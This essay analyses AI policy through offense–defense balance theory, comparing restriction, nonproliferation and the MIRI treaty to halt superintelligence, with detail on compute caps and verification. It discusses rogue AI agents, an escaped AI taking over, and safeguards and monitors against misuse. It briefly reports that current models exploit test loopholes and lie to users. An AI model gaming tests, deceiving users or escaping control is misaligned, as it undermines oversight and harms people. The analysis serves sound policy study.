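# The offense–defense assumptions behind plans to restrict AI and plans to spread it

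## What the offense–defense balance is and why plans for AI depend on it

The offense–defense balance is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing it, for a given attacker, target and goal. Political scientists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why states that want peace so often arm against each other. Writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed it because the same AI system can help both attackers and defenders, and sensible policy depends on which kind of help has the larger effect.

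Hacking is the clearest example. Suppose anyone could run an AI model that breaks into computer networks as well as a human expert does. Some people expect this would be a disaster, because every extortion gang would gain a skill that used to take years to learn, and hospitals and water companies with two overworked technicians would face thousands of expert intruders. Others expect it would make the world safer, because a hospital could run the same model on its own network and fix the holes before a gang found them.

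The evidence so far supports parts of both stories. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey that draws on advisers from more than 30 countries, points out that an AI system that quickly finds flaws in software helps intruders exploit them but also helps owners repair them first. In the final round of a contest for such systems held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one entrant found 77 percent of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real software, along with some that nobody had planted. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an intruder had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the effort in a break-in. The report also notes that operators in critical sectors adopt AI tools slowly because they need reliable tools and no standard way of assuring quality exists, while criminals can use tools without that assurance.

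### From armies to a cost ratio

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic statement of the idea. The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to protect itself make its neighbors less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also threatened every other country with a coast. Jervis argues that how severe the dilemma is depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own.

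He then split the question of advantage in two. The first question is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack it. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

The answer about money determines whether an arms race levels off or keeps growing. The figures in this example are invented, but the reasoning is his. If 50 cents of defense offsets a dollar of offense, a state can answer a rival's extra $100 million with $50 million, the rival then needs at most $25 million to respond, and so on, so total spending stays below $200 million. If offsetting a dollar of offense takes $1.20, the replies to the same $100 million are $120 million, then $144 million, and they keep growing. The answer about timing matters in a crisis, because when striking first gives an advantage,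 even a state that wants nothing from its neighbor has reason to attack before the neighbor does.

Critics complained that this theory had no agreed definition of its central variable and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) responded in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* by defining the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. At a ratio of 3:1, the attacker must spend three dollars for each of the defender's, and the contest is "defense-dominant" because defending is cheaper. At 1:2, attacking is cheaper and the contest is "offense-dominant".

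The term "offense-dominant" has two meanings. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, calls a situation offense-dominant when conquest is easier than usual, even if defending still costs less than attacking. Someone who describes biology or hacking as offense-dominant could mean that attacking is easier than usual or that it costs less than defending, and different evidence bears on each claim. An experiment may show that an AI model makes some attack cheaper without showing whether the attack now costs less than preventing it, because nobody in the experiment was defending.

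Governments have also been bad at judging the balance, which should worry anyone who bases a policy on it. Jervis notes that Bismarck's wars were quick and fairly cheap, so most European leaders before 1914 assumed that the next war would be too and that whoever moved first would win. Trenches and machine guns instead gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Britain and France therefore expected defense to dominate the next war as well, while Germany worked out how to avoid a stalemate by using fast-moving armor. The balance can be hard to judge even after a war. Early analysts of the 1973 Arab–Israeli war concluded that anti-tank missiles, which cost about $20,000 each against half a million dollars or more for a tank, had returned the advantage to defenders, but further study left Jervis unable to reach a firm judgment. Confidence is even harder to justify for AI capabilities that are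 months old or still hypothetical.

### Why the ratio does not belong to a technology

*You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, a 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct, uses an example of three imaginary countries to argue against treating the balance as a property of a technology itself. People often do this when they call walls defensive, missiles offensive, and AI one or the other depending on the speaker.

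Suppose Countryland wants to seize half the territory of its mountainous neighbor, Nationplace, and the attack costs three times as much as the defense, say $30 billion against $10 billion. If Countryland wants all of the territory, Nationplace must stretch its small population across every valley, and defense then costs as much as attack, perhaps $60 billion each. The ratio falls from 3:1 to 1:1, although the weapons and terrain are the same. If Countryland instead attacks Stateground, which has a long, exposed coast, the attack costs half as much as the defense, a ratio of 1:2.

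So the ratio is specific to an attacker, a target and a goal, and a defender who improves one ratio can leave another unchanged. If Nationplace makes only the smaller invasion more expensive, Countryland may decide to try for everything instead. Similarly, a bank that scans its own code every night may become very expensive to hack, but that does little to stop a gang that will settle for any one of ten thousand small firms that scan nothing.

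The example becomes less comfortable when either side might attack. Suppose that Nationplace, should it invade Countryland, could do so for a sixth of what the defense would cost. Countryland now faces a 3:1 ratio when it attacks and a 1:6 ratio when it defends. Multiplying them gives what The Course Correct, citing Glaser and Kaufmann, calls the compound balance:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

A result below 1 means that both countries do better, relative to each other, by attacking. The odds are three to one against Countryland when it attacks and six to one against it when it defends, so Nationplace has the advantage in either role but a larger one when it attacks. Good defenses therefore do not make Nationplace peaceful, and Countryland may feel pressure to attack first even if it would rather not fight.

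Countryland therefore builds a wall along its borders. The wall raises the cost of Nationplace's attack until it equals the cost of defense, so the 1:6 ratio becomes 1:1 and the compound balance rises to 3:1. Both countries now prefer not to attack. But Stateground has a secret stock of contagious pathogens, which it never dared to use because the outbreak would have spread back across the border. The wall removes that fear. If the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground falls to 1:50 as a result, the geometric mean of the two contests is √(3 × 0.02), or roughly 1:4. Countryland has spent billions on defense, and its world is now more offense-dominant.

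The story is contrived, as its author admits in places. A wall that lets travelers through would not contain a disease, and nobody knows whether averaging is the right way to combine several contests. But the idea that a shield can free its owner or someone else to attack has a real history. According to Churchill, whom Jervis quotes, the German foreign minister predicted in 1936 that the countries of Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border and they saw that France could no longer march in. The forts faced France, but they gave countries to Germany's east reason to worry. During the Cold War, arms controllers used the same reasoning to oppose missile defenses for cities, since a state that no longer feared retaliation could do more of what it liked.

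The warning is strongest for rival states, each of which might strike first. The Course Correct grants that it makes sense to treat society as the permanent defender against a lone bioterrorist, and stockpiling vaccines does not give a terrorist's other victims a reason to start a war. The essay criticizes the belief that safety depends mainly on inventing defensive technology faster, which it calls "naive defensive acceleration". Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a program associated with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. It aims to speed up technologies that help people defend more than they help people attack, without centralizing control. The essay considers the program worth pursuing with care, but raises the concern that its supporters neglect alliances and the institutions that investigate and neutralize threats.

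In theory, a shift toward defense can make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Both fare best when defense has a large advantage. As offense gains ground, their welfare falls and then rises again, so a small improvement in defense could leave both states worse off if offense starts with a heavy advantage. The model is a poor fit for threats such as a criminal with a laptop, so the result matters mainly for competition between governments.

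### Three threats and three families of plan

AI makes the definition hard to apply in a new way, because a company that releases a model does not know who the attacker and the defender will be. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) treat society as a whole as the defender and ask whether a given system leaves it more exposed or better protected. They regard most AI as neutral in itself and expect the same system to favor offense in some fields and defense in others. They also think attackers often start ahead, because exploiting one existing weakness takes less coordination than guarding against all of them. Their framing suits a decision about releasing a model to everybody, but society can be better protected on average while small firms without a security team are much more exposed, which is the kind of difference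 the three-country example shows.

Three threats dominate the argument, and they differ in who stands on each side.

One person or a small group could carry out a biological attack that threatens everyone, and people fear that AI will supply the expertise such attackers lack. Defense requires vaccines, treatments, checks on who can order or print DNA, and early detection of outbreaks, most of which must be in place before an attack. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written that there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology, which future technology might conceivably shift.

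In hacking, attackers and defenders use nearly the same skills, and defenders can often fix a flaw permanently once they know about it. The outcome then depends on who finds the flaw first and how quickly the owners of affected systems install the fix.

The last threat is a rogue agent, an AI system that acts outside the authority of its developer or operator. The natural defenders are other AI systems that monitor, contain or outcompete it, so defense depends on whether people can trust those systems and whether they will be good enough. Unlike with the other threats, waiting for the attack may be a poor strategy. The Course Correct lists a misaligned autonomous system among the cases where defenders may have reason to move first.

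Proposals for dealing with these threats fall into three groups. A halt is an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, usually meant to prevent superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). Nonproliferation keeps dangerous capabilities from most actors while some continue to develop them. Diffusion lets the capabilities spread widely, including to defenders, and its more careful versions pair that with d/acc.

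These plans concentrate on who gets AI and much less on banning its offensive uses. Jervis's work explains most of the reason. When people can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, they can agree to ban the offensive ones and keep the rest, as President Roosevelt proposed to the Geneva disarmament conference in 1933. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga objected that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. His objection was too strong for forts and heavy artillery, but it fits a model that finds software flaws fairly well. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer whose model refuses every request about hacking also turns away the people who are trying to fix things. Some developers vet their customers instead, but this is impossible with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

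Every plan therefore depends on two empirical claims. One is about whether attackers or defenders win after a capability has spread to nearly everyone. The other is about whether anybody can stop the spread by means that governments would accept. Jervis drew up a table of four "worlds" from his two variables, and the two claims about AI can be arranged the same way.

| | Governments or companies can stop the spread | Nobody can stop the spread for long |
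|---|---|---|
| **Attackers win once the capability is widespread** | Favors a halt or nonproliferation | Favors delay, with the time spent on building defenses; no plan offers lasting safety as things stand |
| **Defenders win once the capability is widespread** | Favors diffusion, perhaps with a head start for defenders | Favors diffusion with defensive acceleration |

A halt to AI development and nonproliferation fall in the same category, but they need different versions of the claim about attackers. Supporters of nonproliferation have to believe that a dangerous capability is tolerable in a few hands but not in many, and that the few can prevent theft, leaks and independent rediscovery. Supporters of a halt think the capability is dangerous even in a few hands, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes no difference how carefully its builders guard it. Their version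 of the claim about stopping is harder to satisfy, since the halt has to bind even the richest companies and the strongest governments.

The case for releasing AI widely requires more than the claim that defenders would win. If governments could keep a hacking model away from criminals and give it to every hospital and software company without serious drawbacks, that would be better than giving it to everyone, even if defenders would win either way. The case for wide release also depends on showing that selective access fails, or that it sacrifices too many benefits or concentrates too much power.

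In the upper right cell, neither restriction nor openness works, and anyone who accepts the more pessimistic half of each camp's argument ends up there. The remaining option is to use whatever time passes between a capability's first appearance and its general availability. Spending on defense can move a threat from the upper row to the lower one. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2021) finds in simple models that growing investment favors offense at low levels and defense at high ones. Much of the disagreement between supporters of restriction and supporters of d/acc is about how quickly and how far defensive spending can shift the balance.

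The offense–defense balance can differ from one threat to another. Someone can consistently believe that defenders will win at hacking, that attackers will win at biology for the next decade, and that the balance for rogue agents is unknown. But a general-purpose model may provide several of these abilities at once. A government that wants security teams to have the hacking ability and nobody to have the biological one must either trust the developer to remove or block the biological ability, or decide which of the two threats matters more.

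## Superintelligence Strategy: restrict access because attack is easier

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for nonproliferation, in which powerful countries keep the most dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists and small pariah states while companies continue to build better models. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. The three reject a voluntary halt to AI development because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger one.

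Superintelligence Strategy uses a short flowchart to decide which technologies with both civilian and military uses should spread. If a technology favors defenders, everyone should have it. If it favors attackers, the right policy depends on how much damage it could do. The paper calls the policy debatable when the harm stays local, but says governments should limit access when the harm can grow into a catastrophe. A lock-picking kit (the example is not the paper's) may help burglars more than locksmiths, but a burglar robs one house at a time, so reasonable people can disagree about selling the kits. Detailed instructions for making a contagious virus could help someone cause a catastrophe, so under this rule governments should restrict them.

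Under this rule, most of what AI can do should spread freely. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a model's weights (its parameters) has clear benefits, including for safety research. They object to publishing the weights of models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. So their case for restriction depends on showing that attackers have the advantage in biology and in hacking critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water plants.

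### Why they think attackers win

Superintelligence Strategy begins its discussion of biology with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Despite limited expertise, its members killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could give a similar group the expertise it lacks, and they note that some models without safeguards had already outscored experts on virology tests.

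Unlike sarin, which disperses, a virus makes more of itself, so a slow defense does more harm. Researchers need a long time to develop a cure for a new pathogen, and many old viruses still have none. Suppose, for illustration, that an outbreak starts with ten infections and doubles every week. It reaches about 10,000 infections after ten weeks and about 10 million after twenty, so a ten-week delay in producing a drug means about a thousand times as many infections. This growth is the mechanism behind the claim that countermeasures arrive too late.

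The argument about infrastructure depends on patch lag, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and the installation of its fix. At a power station or water plant, it can last years, sometimes decades. The operator may be unable to stop the system long enough to install the fix, the software's maker may have gone out of business, or the plant may depend on old equipment that works only with the old version.

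When a flaw goes unfixed for ten years, intruders have all that time to find it. Until now, few of them had the skill to do much damage with it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, as an example of an operation that only governments and highly skilled specialists could carry out. They expect AI to let novices search for flaws automatically and attack many sites at once. Some of the damage would last, because a burned-out transformer can take years to replace.

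Superintelligence Strategy makes an exception for frequently updated software such as Google's Chrome browser, which has little patch lag and can be more resilient. Its claim about hacking is therefore limited to software that its owners cannot promptly repair, where attackers have the advantage. This fits The Course Correct's point that the balance depends on the target, although Superintelligence Strategy presents its argument under the broader heading that AI is often offense-dominant.

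Superintelligence Strategy cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s American program to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, as evidence against the hope that enough spending on defense would solve the problem. Despite heavy investment, nobody built an impermeable shield, and offense kept its advantage.

### The three levers

Hendrycks and colleagues borrow their methods of restriction from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The first, compute security, means knowing where every high-end AI chip is and preventing smuggling. They compare chips with enriched uranium. In the analyses they cite, the computing power that goes into a model has a correlation above 95 percent with its scores on standard tests, and chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Sellers would need a license that identifies the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would visit to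 check that the chips were still there. A change to a chip's built-in code could let it estimate its location from the delay in signals to several known points. The estimate might be off by a hundred kilometers or more, but it would usually still show which country the chip is in, and a chip in the wrong country could shut itself down.

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it indefinitely. To protect the weights and the research behind them, Superintelligence Strategy recommends that AI companies vet employees, limit access to the weights, and prepare for insiders who might leak a model because they believe everyone should have it. It does not ask companies to keep out a superpower's intelligence services, which it argues would take years and drive away foreign researchers, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American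 AI companies. It considers public release more dangerous than theft by a rival state because release would also give the model to terrorists, who it argues are far more likely than a rival state to make biological weapons. It therefore proposes an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

The remaining safeguards apply to models that people use through a company's own servers. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, scan both questions and answers for weapons content, interrupt the model when its internal processing turns to weapons, and watch for suspicious customer behavior. A virologist with a legitimate need could verify her identity and get fuller access. Each safeguard can fail, but a malicious request has to get past all of them, and Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems withstood tens of thousands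 of attempts before one succeeded. They also want governments to test the safeguards and to presume a developer partly liable if its model helped someone cause a disaster.

For rival great powers, *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on a separate scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state refrains from seeking dominance through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

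### Does the conclusion follow?

The biological argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* is about cures, which do come late. But masks and air filters work against pathogens that nobody has identified yet, and the paper leaves them out. It mentions that companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for known pathogens, but only as a precedent for screening the users of AI models. DNA screening is itself a defense. It can stop someone who has already received all the advice a model can give, and it works whether or not anyone controls the model.

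Defenses of this kind do not have to be very good individually. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If masks halve transmission and better air filtration in shared buildings cuts what remains by 40 percent, each person infects

3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

others. The outbreak shrinks, although neither measure blocked more than half of the transmission and nobody had a cure. The numbers are again invented, and real people take their masks off to eat. But the example shows why missile defense is a poor analogy. A shield that stops 90 percent of a thousand warheads lets a hundred through, and each one can destroy a city. An epidemic ends if each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, so a leaky defense can be enough.

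Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly answer that masks don't help if they are not in the warehouse when the outbreak begins. A country that has prepared nothing does face the attacker's advantage they describe, and it has good reason to restrict models while it prepares. But that advantage results partly from what governments have bought so far, and they can change that. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't estimate what an attack or a defense would cost. They have shown that one important defense is slow, but not that defending costs more than attacking, as Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio would require.

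The infrastructure argument has a similar gap. It assumes that AI will make hacking easier but that patching will stay as slow as it has been. AI could also make repairs easier. A model that programs well might write a missing fix when a plant's software supplier has closed, or adapt new software to run with old equipment. These problems are partly shortages of skilled labor, which AI could relieve. The need to run without interruption is harder to get around, because even a perfect fix doesn't help until someone has a chance to install it.

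Faster repair would not necessarily give defenders the advantage, because AI also helps attackers respond to repairs. Once a supplier publishes a fix, a model can compare the old version with the new one, find the flaw, and attack machines whose owners have not updated. People can measure which side is quicker, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing tested this in practice in 2026.

Restriction could also slow repair indirectly. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that an effort to keep bad actors from using models like Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed governments, may draw money and political attention away from upgrading weak infrastructure. This is a danger if officials treat restriction as a substitute for repair, though a government with enough will could do both.

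The rule is also hard to apply to a whole model, because the same model can look for flaws in Chrome, where defenders do fairly well, and in a water plant's software, where they do badly. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a company should vet its customers and give browser engineers the full model and anonymous strangers a restricted one, but that does not cover open-weight models.

### Terrorists and states

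The three levers target terrorists and small rogue states, so rival great powers can still build, steal or buy the same abilities. The levers therefore give little protection to a power company that fears a foreign government. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction does not fill this gap, because it threatens AI projects that look like a bid for dominance, not hackers who attack a power grid. Ordinary retaliation might deter the hackers' government, but "Superintelligence Strategy" warns that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, which could encourage an adversary to try one.

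The deterrence scheme in "Superintelligence Strategy" may even make the patching problem worse. The paper says a government can spy on most AI companies with only an undisclosed flaw in Slack, the office messaging program, or in the iPhone. It suggests measuring how well deterrence works by counting the serious undisclosed flaws that could disable a major AI project. But a government that keeps a flaw secret for later use leaves everyone else who runs the same software exposed. Deterrence between states depends on AI companies being easy to attack, but much of the software they run also has to be secure to defend against terrorists.

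Great powers also matter because any of them can undo the restriction. A terrorist without the chips to train a strong model can still run one that somebody else has trained and published, which takes far less computing power. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and the best open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by about six months for several years. If that gap persists, American rules alone would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only months. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China will cooperate out of self-interest, as the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons, since terrorists with a pathogen would threaten China too. The hope is plausible, but they wrote in 2025, and an agreement has to come before the first dangerous model is published, since nobody can recall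 a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

The safeguards on closed models look sturdier. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), computer scientist Stephen Casper said that a developer who uses all the available tools can make a closed model very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly so. Casper helped write a Harvard study of how a major AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen, meaning one that kills or badly injures over 50 people or does at least $1 billion of damage. He expects such an attack to involve an open-weight model or a closed model whose developer took less care. That supports what Hendrycks and colleagues say about safeguards, but it also means that a careful company's safeguards do little to stop an attacker who can use a careless company's model.

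Superintelligence Strategy does not claim that restriction will last. An appendix describes nonproliferation as a way to give governments time to make society more resilient and build more durable defenses. The paper has far more detail on tracking chips than on those defenses, which is strange if the defenses are what the time is for. In a reply, the policy researcher Helen Toner discusses how much time nonproliferation gives and what its downsides are.

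### The case for biological defense, and what the authors did next

One critic who published a response to the paper summarized the disagreement in a comment to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The critic argues that restricting models cannot be the main approach, because digital files are so easy to copy and the models are so useful. In the response, the critic puts biological defense first, arguing that current models already give attackers uplift, meaning a better chance of completing a harmful task.

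The premise about uplift is the weakest part of this argument. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* finds that the warnings rest on limited evidence and that well-informed people disagree about how worried to be. A chatbot can gather scattered information far better than a search engine, but it cannot run experiments, and people who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the necessary skills and resources. Even if the premise is true, it does not defeat the case for restriction, because a government that has failed to keep today's models from would-be attackers may still want to stop them from getting a much better one next year.

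The critic's recommendation does not depend on the premise, however. Filters, masks and early detection protect people against a natural pandemic, a laboratory accident, or an attacker who does not use AI, and they still work after a model has leaked. Hendrycks and colleagues could accept these measures as the resilience that their restrictions are meant to allow time to build, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether restriction or resilience deserves more effort. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* recommends doing both. It would delay and restrict broad access to abilities that favor attackers while strengthening the use of AI for defense.

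In 2026, the US government imposed blunter restrictions than the identity checks Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed, which are meant to distinguish a hospital's security team from an extortion gang. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public, both because of the risk of cyberattacks. It lifted the restrictions at the end of June.

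Hendrycks and his coauthors have kept promoting their strategy, but the public debate has concentrated on sabotage between states. In 2025 the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's center, submitted the same program to the US government as advice for its AI Action Plan, listing control of the chip supply chain under nonproliferation. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews arguments about whether states would attack one another's AI projects. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics of this deterrence scheme. In AI Frontiers, the magazine he edits, Hendrycks has since called for identity systems that would make AI agents accountable. In September 2026 he wrote there that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy AIs. Neither essay addresses whether attackers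 or defenders win once an ability has spread.

Wang now leads AI development at Meta, which in 2026 joined Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies in signing an open letter in favor of open-weight models. According to Astral Codex Ten, supporters of that position say that criminals will get such models whatever the law says and that everyone else can use them for defense. In 2025, Superintelligence Strategy, which Wang co-wrote, called the "hands-off" strategy neither credible nor coherent. Supporters of that strategy wanted companies to keep releasing advanced American models on the ground that AI favors defenders. Meta's signature does not show what Wang himself believes, and the letter is compatible with keeping a few especially dangerous models closed. Anthropic did not sign. It said that it supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities, which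 is close to the paper's rule, but Astral Codex Ten reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

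## The proposed treaty to halt work on superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues would let careful companies keep building stronger models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, thinks nobody can safely build a superintelligence with present methods, however careful they are. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to cap the computation used to train AI models, move most AI chips to sites that inspectors can visit, and ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. People could keep using existing models. The halt would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence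 safely, which might take decades.

### Why one superintelligence would be enough

The treaty's premise comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty makes a slightly weaker claim, that catastrophe is the most likely outcome.

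The argument for the treaty is partly that nobody can reliably read a model's goals or set them. Engineers train a model with an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. The argument is also that a system would defeat everyone who opposed it if its goals conflicted with human survival and it could outthink them all. It might kill people deliberately to stop them from building a rival AI, or kill them as a side effect of doing something else, and in either case there would be no second attempt.

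This is the most extreme possible claim about the offense–defense balance, because it implies that people and weaker AI systems could not defend themselves, whatever resources they had. It also explains why the treaty has to be stricter than its nuclear model, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

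As evidence about goals, the treaty's proponents point out that current models exploit loopholes in tests and lie to users despite their developers' efforts, and that people can still trick models into breaking their rules. This shows that developers cannot reliably control today's models. It does not show that they would fail with every future one, and it is little evidence about whether a hostile superintelligence would win. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as any AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity, so by definition nobody could stop a hostile one. It remains uncertain whether companies are close to building such a system, and whether trustworthy but weaker AI systems could contain a rogue one before it became that powerful.

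Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, so their argument does not depend on the book's near certainty. They compare this with the nuclear industry, which takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at everything.

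The 10 percent argument is easier to accept, but it makes the treaty's effectiveness matter more. Someone who is sure that the alternative is extinction will take almost any chance of stopping it, but for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, the decision depends on how much of that risk the treaty would remove. A halt that cuts it to 1 percent might be worth decades of delayed medicines. A halt that is often evaded, cuts the risk only to 9 percent and makes war between great powers more likely might not be.

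### A different claim from the one about terrorists

MIRI argues that attackers will win, as do Hendrycks and colleagues in their discussion of terrorists, but neither argument implies the other. A terrorist with an AI model is still a person with little money and few helpers, and the people trying to stop him may have better models. In MIRI's scenario, the AI itself is the attacker, and its opponents have nothing as capable and cannot recover from a single failure.

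An epidemiologist might expect AI to remain a tool that its owners control but think one bioterrorist with a good model could spread a virus faster than anyone could make a vaccine. She should favor nonproliferation, but she would have no reason to stop a careful company from training its next model. A network engineer might think that software companies will fix flaws faster than criminals can exploit them and that masks would contain an epidemic, but that a superintelligence would defeat everyone. He should favor the halt, and he might be happy for anyone to download today's models.

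The draft would suit the engineer surprisingly well, because none of its fifteen articles deals with publishing a model's weights. Scher and colleagues also accept that nobody can stop people from using the open-weight models already in circulation. Hendrycks and colleagues want a ban on publishing models with an expert virologist's skills, but that would need a separate agreement.

Scher and colleagues use a version of the terrorist claim as a supporting argument. Some readers will object that society can adapt to dangerous AI by building defenses, as it has with other technologies. They reply that attackers may have the advantage for a time even where defenders eventually win, as with hacking. They also think AI will almost certainly lead to at least one catastrophic technology that is too hard to defend against. Their candidates are biological weapons, advanced nanotechnology and new methods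 of psychological manipulation.

This is an argument from numbers, and an invented example shows how it works. If AI leads to 20 powerful technologies and each has a 10 percent chance of being impossible to defend against, the chance that at least one is impossible to defend against is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

With three such technologies, the chance would be about 27 percent. Nobody knows how many there will be or how likely each is to favor attackers, so the paper's "overwhelmingly likely" is a judgment. Someone also has to use the technology, so it matters who has it.

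The two claims can overlap in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escaped AI that hacks humanoid robots and uses them to spread biological weapons. Air filters would make that plan harder, but Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a superintelligence to think of a plan nobody had prepared for. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a halt, but they also accept that losing control of one powerful system might be irreversible.

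### What the treaty would limit

The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. Its main cap is 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits code and data in advance, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
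| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Some developers had already exceeded the cap. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a level that they believe is safe with current methods and leaves some margin for better ones. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree.

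The treaty would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be at a declared site. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the agency's approval. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onward, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the treaty.

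The 16-chip threshold follows from the training caps. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unregistered cluster is a slow way to break the main ban. The limit on further training is easier to break. By the same arithmetic, someone with a cluster of legal size could train an open-weight model past that limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days.

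A limit on computation would become less effective if training methods kept improving, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, and improvements to AI chips or their manufacture. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate models, could continue. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they cite a precedent in the American law on nuclear weapons, which treats certain information as secret from the moment somebody produces it, even outside the government.

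### Would governments cheat?

Hendrycks and colleagues object to a voluntary moratorium that would begin immediately or when AI systems showed hazardous abilities such as hacking or operating on their own. They argue that armed forces want those abilities, so countries would suspect each other of continuing in secret. They also argue that a treaty would be "toothless" without verification, and that some states would break it without the threat of force.

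The MIRI draft provides for both inspection and force, so it avoids the simplest version of this objection. But the objection is also partly about what governments want, and inspections can help only with distrust.

Large sites are easy to find because a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellite images can show its power lines. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. For each size, they compare the time a cluster would need to train a model at the banned level with the time by which inspectors should have found every cluster at least that large.

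| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors should have found it by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

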